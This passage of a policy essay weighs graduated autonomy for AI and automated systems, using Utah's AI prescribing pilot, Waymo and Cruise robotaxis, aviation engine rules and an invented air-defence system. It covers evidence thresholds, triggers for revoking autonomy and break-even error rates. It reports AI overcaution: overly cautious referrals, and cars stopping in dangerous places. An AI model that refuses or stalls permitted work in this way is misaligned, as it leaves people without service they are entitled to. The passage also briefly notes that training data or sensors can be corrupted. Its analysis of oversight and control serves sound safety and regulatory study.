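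The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a failing kidney and the AI had no access to laboratory results, the physician might well approve the same mistake. According to a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* cited by Nonalgorithmic, there is no public evidence that the system can see such results. Agreement between the AI and the physicians therefore does not establish that a renewal was correct. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes to the state, but only those it becomes aware of.

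According to slides from the State of Utah, physician reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring about everyday quality, but disagreement among physicians makes the agreement rate a poor measure of rare errors. If two competent physicians differ in nine cases out of 100, one extra dangerous error in every 1,000 cases will not show up in the overall rate. To find such errors, someone has to investigate each disagreement. The state says it does this, and it found generally mild risks.

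Nonalgorithmic also gives later figures, covering January to September, from an investigation published by the Utah broadcaster KUER. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. If the AI had completed all 13, they made up more than 2% of its completed renewals. Doctronic has said publicly that there were no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are checking its data for the state.

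Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, counts the physician reviews among the scheme's meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) considers the scheme a flawed model for regulators to copy. Reviewing every renewal before issue protects the first patients, but the scheme is weak in how it decides when to stop these reviews, because the numbers 250 and 1,000 do not come from any stated limit on lethal errors.

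### Driverless cars in California

California has promoted driverless cars step by step for longer. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test with a safety driver, test without one, and finally offer the cars for public use. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, went through these stages over several years:

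| Date | What Waymo could do in California |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Test on public roads with nobody at the wheel |
| February 2022 | Charge for rides with a safety driver |
| November 2022 | Give the public free rides without a driver |
| August 2023 | Charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour |

Waymo did not offer the public driverless rides on the state's motorways until November 2025. The permits thus separated changes to who is in the car, whether passengers pay, and where it drives, though a company might prefer to make them together. If a fault appears after a single change, its cause is easier to find.

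The 2018 Scientific American opinion piece *To Make Autonomous Vehicles Safe, We Have to Rethink "Autonomous" and "Safe"* recommended a slow rollout of this kind, starting in tightly limited conditions. It quoted Avery Ash of the traffic data company INRIX, who warned that no test could cover every scenario and that a car with an excellent record might still be dangerous in rain at night. A million miles driven in dry weather therefore doesn't justify a permit to drive in rain.

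Rules that the DMV drafted in 2025 set a minimum of 50,000 test miles for cars at one stage before the company can apply for the next, and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Fifty thousand miles without a death supports a rate below 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles, some 5,500 times the human rate. Even crashes are too rare to measure over that distance. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so an average driver would expect about 0.1 in 50,000 miles. The minimum can keep out a company that has barely tested its cars, but the case for safety has to come from elsewhere. (The next section compares the cars' crash record with that of human drivers.)

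### Airliners far from an airport

Aviation regulators set a more convincing precedent, because they tied each step to a measurable failure rate. From 1953, American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' single-engine flight of an airport, because the second engine might fail before the aircraft could land. In 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft with a good record, and in 1988 it allowed 180. In 2011 it approved some Boeing 777s for 330.

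To qualify, the engines had to shut down in flight less often at each step. If the two engines fail independently, the chance of losing both is twice the hourly rate for one engine, multiplied by the chance that the other fails during the diversion:

2 × λ × λT

Here λ is the shutdown rate per engine hour and T is the diversion time in hours.

| Diversion time | Highest shutdown rate per engine | Chance of losing both engines, per flight hour |
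|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 hours | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 hours | about 1 in 400 million |
| 330 minutes | 1 in 100,000 hours | about 1 in 900 million |

The permitted distance nearly tripled between the first row and the last, while the chance of losing both engines fell to about a ninth. Nobody could have confirmed the figures in the right-hand column by waiting for double failures. But regulators could count single shutdowns without waiting for deaths, because an airliner with one engine shut down can normally land safely. A large fleet flies 150,000 engine hours in weeks, and under the rule of three, that many hours without a shutdown support a rate below one per 50,000 hours.

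The calculation fails if one cause can stop both engines. In 1983 mechanics left the same oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three lost oil and stopped, and the crew restarted one just in time to land at Miami. Rules for long flights over water therefore limit when one mechanic may do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit.

Regulators also tightened limits when the evidence changed. In April 2018 the FAA let Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines keep flying, but required them to stay within 140 minutes of an airport instead of 330. Blades in these engines could crack, and running one engine hard for hours after the other had stopped made a second failure more likely.

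The air defence authority can use the same method by looking for frequent errors that can kill someone only when they coincide. A wrong shot inside the boundary happens only when the system misclassifies a target and the guard fails to block the error. The authority can count misclassifications and guard failures separately, then test whether they tend to occur together. This takes far less time than waiting for wrong shots, though a shared cause would make the estimate wrong, as it does for engines.

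### Triggers for taking autonomy back

An authority that waits until after a failure to decide what counts as a reason to step back will do so under pressure from people who want to carry on. It can avoid much of the argument by writing the triggers beforehand. For the invented system they might look like this:

| What the system may do | Evidence needed to begin | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|
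| Classify tracks silently | Tests in simulation | (it has no permission to lose) |
| Recommend shots for the officer to approve | A year of silent running with no airliner marked hostile | An airliner marked hostile |
| Fire by itself at low, slow tracks | 120,000 error-free recordings of light aircraft, with the guard and second radar working | Any civil aircraft marked hostile inside the boundary, even if the guard blocks the shot |
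| Fire by itself at all tracks | 3 billion error-free trials | (nobody can collect the evidence to begin) |

One error is enough for the third row because it should be so unlikely. At one error per 40,000 civil tracks and 100 such tracks a year, the system should make a mistake about once in 400 years. If it makes one in its first year, either something very unlikely has happened or the true error rate is much higher. A rate of one in 1,000 would make a first-year error about 40 times as likely.

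The authority also needs triggers that react before the first lethal error. The main radar wrongly places about 100 airliners a year in the low, slow class, or about eight a month, and air traffic control's radar exposes nearly all of these mistakes. Suppose the system loses its permission whenever there are 20 such mistakes in a month. If the radar's error rate hasn't changed, this will happen by chance about once in 200 years. If the rate has doubled, the trigger will catch it after about four months on average. A threshold of 15 would catch the increase sooner but cause more false alarms, each of which leaves the officer with more drones to judge.

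Withdrawing autonomy is practical only if the equipment allows it. The 2021 DoD guide recommends "flexible autonomy", which lets people switch autonomous behaviours on or off after deployment without reprogramming, so they can grant more autonomy as confidence grows and revoke it quickly when confidence falls. Near the city, one switch should return control of firing to the officer while the system continues to track aircraft and warn the crew. The crew will hesitate to stop automatic fire during a raid if they can do so only by shutting down the whole system.

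The guide makes an exception for functions meant to reduce risk, which would include the invented system's guard, and allows designers to restrict who may switch them off. It also recommends that no unmanned system be able to override a human request to regain control.

### Who may pull back

DoD's guide leaves the authority to revoke control with the human commander, and warns that the commander needs enough time and information to use it. In the air defence example, any officer on duty should be able to stop automatic fire at once. Only someone outside the battery who has read the evidence should be able to restore it. Stopping fire by mistake can lead to deaths if a drone gets through, but the decision is easy to reverse.

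The people who first notice a problem often have no power to act on it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), physicians were still approving every renewal, and the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

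That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, when a physician could stop each error. It is less reassuring for the later phases, because the agreement does not say how poor a result must be to count as missing a benchmark. The board can only advise. The state and Doctronic may each end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but neither is required to. The state has withdrawn autonomy once, in a small way, by removing a drug from the list.

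A school district in Austin, Texas, was in a similar position in late 2025. It reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including several times after Waymo had updated the software. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. In December the company recalled more than 3,000 cars over the fault.

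In Waymo's recall, the company sent the cars new software, and they kept driving. The district had asked for an actual reduction in autonomy, for a few hours a day. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did pause its driverless operations in April 2025, after one of its cars crashed in Las Vegas. It then recalled 270 vehicles and resumed with new software.

### The Cruise suspension

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire department had reported that robotaxis got in its crews' way dozens of times. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and the company agreed.

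On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software then treated the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Such a car normally pulls over to reach a safe state, but this time doing so made her injuries worse.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and within days Cruise had stopped driverless operations across the country. The DMV said the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. It also said company staff had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this at first, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash and paid a fine. General Motors, its owner, ended the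 robotaxi business in December 2024.

The withdrawal worked, but it was slow because the regulator depended on the company's account. A trigger is of little use if the operator can keep others from learning that the system has reached it. The air defence authority should therefore receive the system's logs directly and treat missing logs as a reason to suspend.

The DMV's 2025 draft rules would give the agency more choices between doing nothing and suspending a permit. It could limit a fleet's size, speed or operating area, or the weather in which it drives. A regulator may be more willing to act early if the first restriction is small.

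### When an update resets the evidence

A software update can invalidate the evidence from 120,000 failure-free trials, because those trials tested a different system. Under DoD's guide, if a machine that learns in service changes its decision rules after engineers have validated them, the validation no longer holds, and the machine must not act on what it has learned until engineers have validated that too. Identical machines that learn separately also become different from one another, so evidence about one no longer covers the others.

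Unchanged software can become dangerous when the conditions it runs in change. The guide cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. Engineers had reused a module from Ariane 4, where it worked. On the new rocket, a number grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it, and the resulting fault sent the rocket off course. Similarly, if an airline opens a new route near the invented city, some of the old trials may no longer apply.

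Doctronic's experience shows why a developer might make such changes. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's referrals to be overly cautious, and Fierce Healthcare quotes the company's co-chief executive as saying that it can "tune the system" to approve more. TechTarget reports that the state called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system but looks forward to reducing it in the long term. A retuned system would approve cases that the old one would have referred to physicians, and it would have no record of acting alone on them. The physician reviews should therefore start again, at least for those cases.

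Having to gather all the evidence again after every minor change would discourage engineers from fixing faults, so the authority needs a faster way to check new versions. It could run each one on the 120,000 recordings in a few hours. But if the engineers see which recordings the classifier got wrong, they can correct those cases and little else. An independent body should hold the recordings, report only whether the version passed, and replace some of the recordings each time.

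The guard does not have to be proven again when the classifier changes, but silent running is harder to repeat. The radar detects only about eight civil aircraft a month inside the boundary, so a supplier that updates the classifier monthly will never complete a meaningful trial on site. The authority could limit updates to two a year and, after each one, return control of firing to the officer until the new version passes its trial.

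### How ladders go wrong

The easiest mistake is to extend a system's autonomy just because time has passed. Utah's agreements run for 12 months, and a company nearing the end of that period will want to show progress. But a year without an incident would cover only 100 civil aircraft inside the invented system's boundary. By the rule of three, that supports an error rate below one in 33, when the authority needs one in 40,000. If raids take up 20 hours a year, the crew will also have had less than a day's experience of the system in combat.

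The number of cases reviewed is a better basis for extending autonomy than the number of months elapsed, but only if those cases include the dangerous ones. Suppose a prescribing system completes 10,000 renewals a year and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Physicians who review a random 5% of renewals have a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten dangerous ones. They would do better to review every renewal of a high-risk drug such as apixaban and a small sample of the rest. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic plans to review 10% of cases in its second phase, although the agreement calls for reviewing all of them. Reviewing so few would remove most of the evidence that this phase is supposed to produce.

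Withdrawing autonomy gets harder as people come to rely on a system. Doctronic describes repeat use as "off the charts", and patients who have given up their regular appointments may have nowhere else to go for a refill. A city under attack has an even stronger reason to keep its automatic defences on. If it withdraws their autonomy, people will see every drone that gets through, but they won't know whether the change stopped the defences from shooting down an airliner.

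Staff cuts can make it impossible in practice to withdraw autonomy. Suppose the authority cuts the battery from five officers to one because the system handles most drones. If a trigger later returns firing decisions to the crew, the remaining officer will be able to clear only one drone in five, and may not have made such a decision for months. As long as the authority wants to be able to withdraw autonomy, it has to keep enough officers on the rota and let them handle some raids without automatic fire.

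## Counting the lives and usefulness that limits cost

Keeping five officers on the rota costs money, but tight limits also have a more serious effect: people can die while a system waits for permission. When a raid arrives all at once, the officer near the invented city runs out of time, and drones that the software could have stopped get through. A regulator faces the same problem with driverless cars. If they crash less often than human drivers do, holding them back for another year of tests leaves that year's driving to people, who will crash more often.

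Deaths caused by limits on AI are easy to overlook because they rarely look like anyone's mistake. If a drone strikes during the 20 seconds an officer spends checking, the deaths look like the enemy's doing, whereas shooting down an airliner would lead to an inquiry. A patient who has a stroke after running out of a blood thinner does not appear in a prescribing program's error record. In Utah's Doctronic pilot, the AI left most requests uncompleted, and the published figures do not show how many of those patients went without their medicine.

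### Waiting for a nearly perfect car

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND tried to count such deaths in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared selling driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they modelled for the United States.

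| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year in which the cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this example, partly because cars on the road gather experience and improve faster. But the early cars become about 90% safer than people by 2035, only five years before the late ones go on sale, so most of the difference must come from the 20 years of waiting, when nobody can buy one. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every future that Kalra and Groves tried, and in most of them it also saved more in the short run. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the number saved at thousands over 15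 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) vary factors including how widely automated cars spread, how much more people travel, how safe the cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model leaves out hacking, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*. That is a large omission, because a hacker or a bad update could affect every car at once. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, though RAND says this did not influence the work.

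The comparison assumes that the cars are 10% safer on the day they go on sale. Kalra told Transport Topics that no one yet knew how to demonstrate that. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so if the regulator is mistaken and the cars are 10% more dangerous, they would cause about 37 extra deaths a year if they drove 1% of all miles and about 3,000 if they drove 80%. A regulator who is unsure can therefore release a few cars early at little risk, which supports graduated autonomy as much as it supports early release.

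Waymo's history since then suggests that a company does not have to choose between mass release and waiting. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in a limited area of Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Those miles were less than 0.01% of the 3.2 trillion that Americans drove in 2022, so the cars passed the 75% mark, at least for injuries, without first spreading across the country.

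But a small fleet also prevents few crashes. When its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, suspending the fleet for 90 days would lead to about 11 more such crashes if human drivers covered the same miles.

### The newest crash record

Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The counts in this table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, through June 2026.

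| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Injury crashes involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury crashes involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

These are the company's own figures, but outsiders have checked an earlier part of the record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even a scraped bumper, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes of automated cars and kept only those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported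 to the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries or deaths.

The average combines cities with different results. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where there was little data. The check also covers only one company, because no other operator publishes the miles it drives in enough detail. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns that federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion.

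Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. A human-driven car always contains someone who can be hurt, but about half of the Waymo cars in the institute's sample had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 66% of fairly severe crashes injured someone when a human was driving, compared with 28% for all driverless cars and 44% for driverless cars with people inside. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes did. So the cars do seem to avoid severe crashes, but the injury figures overstate how much safer a passenger is.

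The record also leaves out freeways, where Waymo began offering public rides in California only in November 2025. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state had ordered the cars off them. Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A regulator who had relied on the surface-street record to judge freeway driving would have missed the problem.

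### Deaths as opposed to injuries

There is much less evidence about deaths. In the institute's study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce an average of 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths, because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result. Its category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, unless some are missing because Waymo could not get the police report. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, and one or none about 2% of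 the time.

At least one person has died in a crash with a driverless Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* mentions a motorcyclist who ran into the back of one in September 2025, was thrown into the path of another car and died in hospital. Kalra and Paddock's test required 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo has driven almost that many. But this death would count against the car regardless of who was to blame, so the test now requires about 430 million miles with no further deaths.

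Since serious injuries have fallen by 95%, deaths have probably fallen too. It is less certain how many people could die in rare failures that differ from ordinary crashes. In April 2026, the Chinese company Apollo Go's robotaxis suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI. A good earlier safety record per mile would not have predicted this.

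Limits can also cause crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and where Waymo had made a mistake, it was nearly always excessive caution. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto one, where it stopped in a lane with no shoulder. About two minutes later, a driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The car followed its operating limits by stopping, but driving to the next exit would have endangered fewer people.

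### What autonomy gains a weapon

Americans for Responsible Innovation supports a legal minimum for human control but grants that autonomy has three military benefits. Software can search far more sensor data than people can, give commanders a picture of the battle sooner, and keep a weapon working when the enemy cuts its radio link. The group considers the last benefit the strongest case for removing the human, since a drone that needs approval is useless once it is jammed. But jamming, the situation in which autonomy is most useful, also makes an autonomous drone's errors hardest to stop because nobody can recall it.

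Some of these benefits do not require a weapon to fire by itself. Searching data and informing commanders happen before anyone decides to shoot, and Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, does both while people choose the targets. Jamming also matters less when the person is close to the weapon. The officer near the invented city could be connected to the launcher by cable, which an enemy cannot jam by radio. But an enemy could still jam an interceptor drone that needs a radio link for its final approach.

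The attack by autonomous Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut, which became widely known in 2026, gives little indication of how much autonomy adds. The technology site Ars Technica described it in June as a one-time test. Measuring the gain would require sending similar drones with human pilots against similar targets under the same jamming. The account by Castellanos-Jankiewicz includes neither such a comparison nor information on what most of the drones hit.

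The US Air Force compared military planners with AI tools in trials in Las Vegas in 2025. The planners took about 19 minutes to draw up plans for a simulated battle, and evaluators judged 48% of their plans workable. The AI tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. Robert Claude, a Space Force general, said of an earlier trial that the AI produced plans quickly but not all of them were viable.

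This comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because it matches the best tool against all the human planners. It also concerns plans that an officer could read and reject. An error rate of 3% is excellent for such plans, but far too high for a system that fires by itself.

In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper from the research organisation CNA, Lewis (2018) argues that governments should look for ways AI could make war less harmful, as well as for dangers. He also warns that people can guard against the wrong risk. A new chief executive of the oil company BP made staff put lids on their coffee cups when walking, and three years later the company's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. A limit on autonomy can likewise take up attention that is needed elsewhere. If five officers spend every raid approving shots at obvious drones, nobody may be left to notice an airliner whose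 transponder has failed.

### The side that holds back

Advocates of faster adoption argue that a country which restrains its weapons will lose to one that does not. They say that if the enemy's software fires within a second and the country's own waits 20 seconds for an officer, the enemy wins the exchange, and then its rules govern how the war is fought. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that this fear makes governments reluctant to regulate alone. The Pentagon seems to share it. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that the department has judged moving slowly to be worse than moving before it settles questions of safety and oversight, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called for adoption at "wartime speed".

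The argument holds where speed or jamming decides the outcome and the weapon works. Simmons-Edler and colleagues doubt that it will, because AI weapons may fail in conditions their makers didn't test. Removing the human may then produce a weapon that reacts quickly but makes mistakes. Errors can harm a weapon's own side, as they did when Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Officials who can't tell how effective the new weapons will be may also overestimate them for fear of investing too little, and a rival who sees the spending then does the same.

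An enemy can also exploit an autonomous system by corrupting its training data or feeding its sensors false signals. In that case, the side with an officer overseeing its system may have the advantage. Many limits, such as a rule against targeting civilian petrol stations, do not slow any weapon down.

It is possible to estimate how far an unrestrained enemy should change the invented city's limits, but this first requires the price of approval.

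### The break-even error rate

Suppose that waiting for approval lets 10 more drones through each year than automatic fire would. Each kills one person, so approval costs 10 lives a year. If the system fires without approval and errs on a share p of civil tracks, its wrong shots kill

100,000 × 100 × p

people a year. If an officer would stop every wrong shot, the two costs are equal at p = 10 / 10,000,000, or one in a million. Below that error rate approval costs more lives than it saves.

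Officers don't stop every wrong shot. If they catch only a share c, approval costs 10 lives a year plus the errors that get past them:

10 + (1 − c) × 100,000 × 100 × p

Setting this equal to the cost of automatic fire gives

p = (1 in a million) / c

If officers catch half of the errors, the break-even rate rises to one in 500,000, and if they catch a tenth, it rises to one in 100,000. If they catch none, requiring approval results in 10 deaths a year and saves nobody at any error rate. Poor review is therefore a reason to improve the review or drop it, and a very weak reason to keep it as a formality.

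The table below shows how many people would die each year if an officer resisted wrong advice as well as the West Point cadets did, and so caught 91.7% of errors. It leaves out drones that get through either way.

| Wrong requests or shots per civil track | Deaths without approval | Deaths with approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 18.3 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 10.8 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 10.1 |
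| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 10 |

If the supplier's best estimate of one in a million is right, requiring approval makes little difference to the number of deaths. If the true rate is ten times lower, approval leads to about nine more deaths a year, and if it is ten times higher, approval saves about 82 lives a year. Approval therefore protects against the possibility that the supplier's estimate is too low, but it causes 10 deaths a year before counting the lives it saves.

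The table raises a problem for the authority's limit of 0.01 expected deaths, which allows automatic fire only at an error rate of one in a billion. By this count, refusing a system that errs once in 10 million tracks means accepting nine avoidable deaths a year.

An enemy that doesn't limit its own AI's autonomy raises the break-even error rate only in proportion to the extra drones it can send. If autonomy let it send twice as many drones through the jamming, and the approval requirement then let 20 more of them hit the city, the break-even rate would rise from one in a million to one in 500,000. The enemy would have to send ten times as many drones as before to justify an error rate of one in 100,000. Competition is therefore a reason to loosen limits somewhat, by an amount the authority can calculate, but not to abandon them.

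Requiring approval need not lead to 10 deaths, either. With a radar that detects drones from 10 kilometres away, one officer has time to approve firing on all five drones in a raid, so a better radar could prevent some of those deaths.

### Dropping approval inside the boundary

The authority can require approval for some targets and not others. Low, slow tracks include 80 of the year's 100 drones and only 100 light aircraft, each with four people aboard. If delay affects all drones equally, letting the system fire at low, slow tracks without approval would save eight of the 10 lives lost to delay. The other two would still be lost because the remaining targets would need approval.

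Wrong shots inside the boundary kill 100 × 4 × p people a year, where p is the error rate. At an error rate of one in 50, these deaths equal the eight lives saved, provided a second radar keeps nearly all the airliners out. The authority's own limit inside the boundary is one in 40,000.

The difference between these rates matters because a lower rate takes longer to demonstrate. By the rule of three, 150 error-free recordings of different light aircraft would be enough to support a rate of one in 50, while one in 40,000 takes 120,000 recordings and perhaps two years. If delay leads to eight deaths a year, the longer test leads to 16. If the classifier's true error rate on light aircraft is one in 1,000, which the supplier's average cannot rule out, two years of automatic fire would kill an expected 0.8 people. Kalra and Groves's argument therefore applies fully here, because an authority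 that waits for a nearly perfect system could lose many more people than the imperfect one would kill.

### Whether every death should count the same

The break-even calculation counts a passenger killed by the city's own missile the same as a resident killed by an enemy drone. Many people would object that killing is worse than failing to save. The philosopher Philippa Foot defended a version of this view in 1967. In one of her examples, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but the fumes would kill another patient who cannot be moved. Foot thought it would be wrong to make the gas, even though nobody wants that patient to die, because she held that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them.

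James Rachels argued against the distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 with two cases. In the first, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. In the second, a man plans to do the same, but the child slips under the water and the man watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first.

An authority that accepts Foot's view can still ask how much stricter the duty not to kill is than the duty to save. If it counts each death from a wrong shot as w deaths from drones, the break-even rate becomes one in a million divided by w, so a limit of one in a billion sets w at 1,000. Someone who thinks killing is twice or even ten times as bad as failing to save cannot defend that limit on this ground alone. Foot's patient is also certain to die, while each passenger near the city faces a very small risk. Most people accept that ambulances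 drive fast past pedestrians, although this occasionally kills one.

The distinction matters less for cars. Pedestrians will die in crashes whether a regulator permits driverless cars or leaves driving to people, and the regulator will have allowed the deaths in either case.

Who bears the risk also matters. At one wrong shot per million tracks, each flight past the city carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. If the city has a million residents, 10 extra drone deaths a year give each of them a risk of one in 100,000. A resident who flies past fewer than ten times a year is therefore safer with automatic fire. A flight attendant who passes 500 times a year bears an annual risk of one in 2,000, and a foreign traveller who never visits the city bears some risk for no benefit. The authority might reasonably demand a lower error rate on their behalf, or at least tell the airlines about the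 risk so that they can fly elsewhere.

Driverless cars could have created a similar conflict between passengers and people on the street. Teoh and colleagues had data on too few crashes with cyclists to tell whether Waymo's cars hit them more or less often than human drivers do. In the larger record since then, cyclists and pedestrians seem to benefit at least as much as everyone else.

A single error can destroy public trust and halt a technology that would have saved many lives. Teoh and colleagues note that one crash each was enough to end Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes. In RAND's account, Kalra warned that a backlash could stop the whole industry and cause the greatest loss of life, and favoured a middle course between releasing the cars early and waiting until they are nearly perfect. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, complains in GHSA's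 *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) takes the opposite view, that being safer than human drivers is far too low a standard.

The calculation can include this effect. If shooting down an airliner led the government to switch off the city's defences for a year, drones would kill up to 100 more people. Each wrong shot would then lead to as many as 200 deaths instead of 100, and the break-even rate would fall to one in 2 million. That is a substantial correction, but the rate is still far above one in a billion.

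Uncertainty about p can change the answer much more, because even a small chance of a very high error rate can greatly raise the expected number of deaths. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the error rate is one in 10 million but think there is a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000, perhaps because an enemy has found a way to trick the system. The likelier rate is a tenth of the break-even rate, but the average weighted by probability is about one in 100,000. At that rate, automatic fire would kill about 100 people a year and approved fire about 18.

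The authority could try automatic fire and restore approval after the first wrong shot. If the system is bad, the trial kills 100 people, so a 10% chance of that means an expected loss of 10 lives. If the system is good, it saves nine more lives a year, and the expected gain exceeds the expected loss after about 15 months. Many people would still refuse the trial because it would use airline passengers to find out whether the system works. Anyone who refuses for this reason is relying on the difference between killing and failing to save, and has to accept the drone deaths that follow.

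Combining two boundaries avoids most of this conflict. If the system may fire by itself only at low, slow tracks and only during the 20 hours of raids each year, it meets about one light aircraft every four years. The authority's strict limit of 0.01 expected deaths then allows an error rate of about one in 90. About 275 error-free recordings can support that rate. All the drones come in raids, so the city still saves the eight lives. Requiring approval for faster and higher targets still leads to two deaths a year, unless the authority buys a radar that gives the officer more time.

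## Writing the limits into contracts, permits and law

The authority near the invented city can now justify its limits with numbers, but nobody is yet obliged to keep them. A new commander could drop them after a bad night, and a supplier could deliver an update that doesn't enforce them. A software company can bind its customers by contract, an armed force can bind its officers by internal order, and states can bind themselves by treaty or their citizens by law. Each of these methods works only if someone can detect a breach and has the power to act on it.

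### A developer's terms of use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had looser terms than ordinary customers. For instance, it could use the model for offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how these two restrictions led to a lawsuit.

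In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept the phrase "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. As the judge, Rita Lin, later pointed out, the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

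Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which the government typically reserves for foreign adversaries (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

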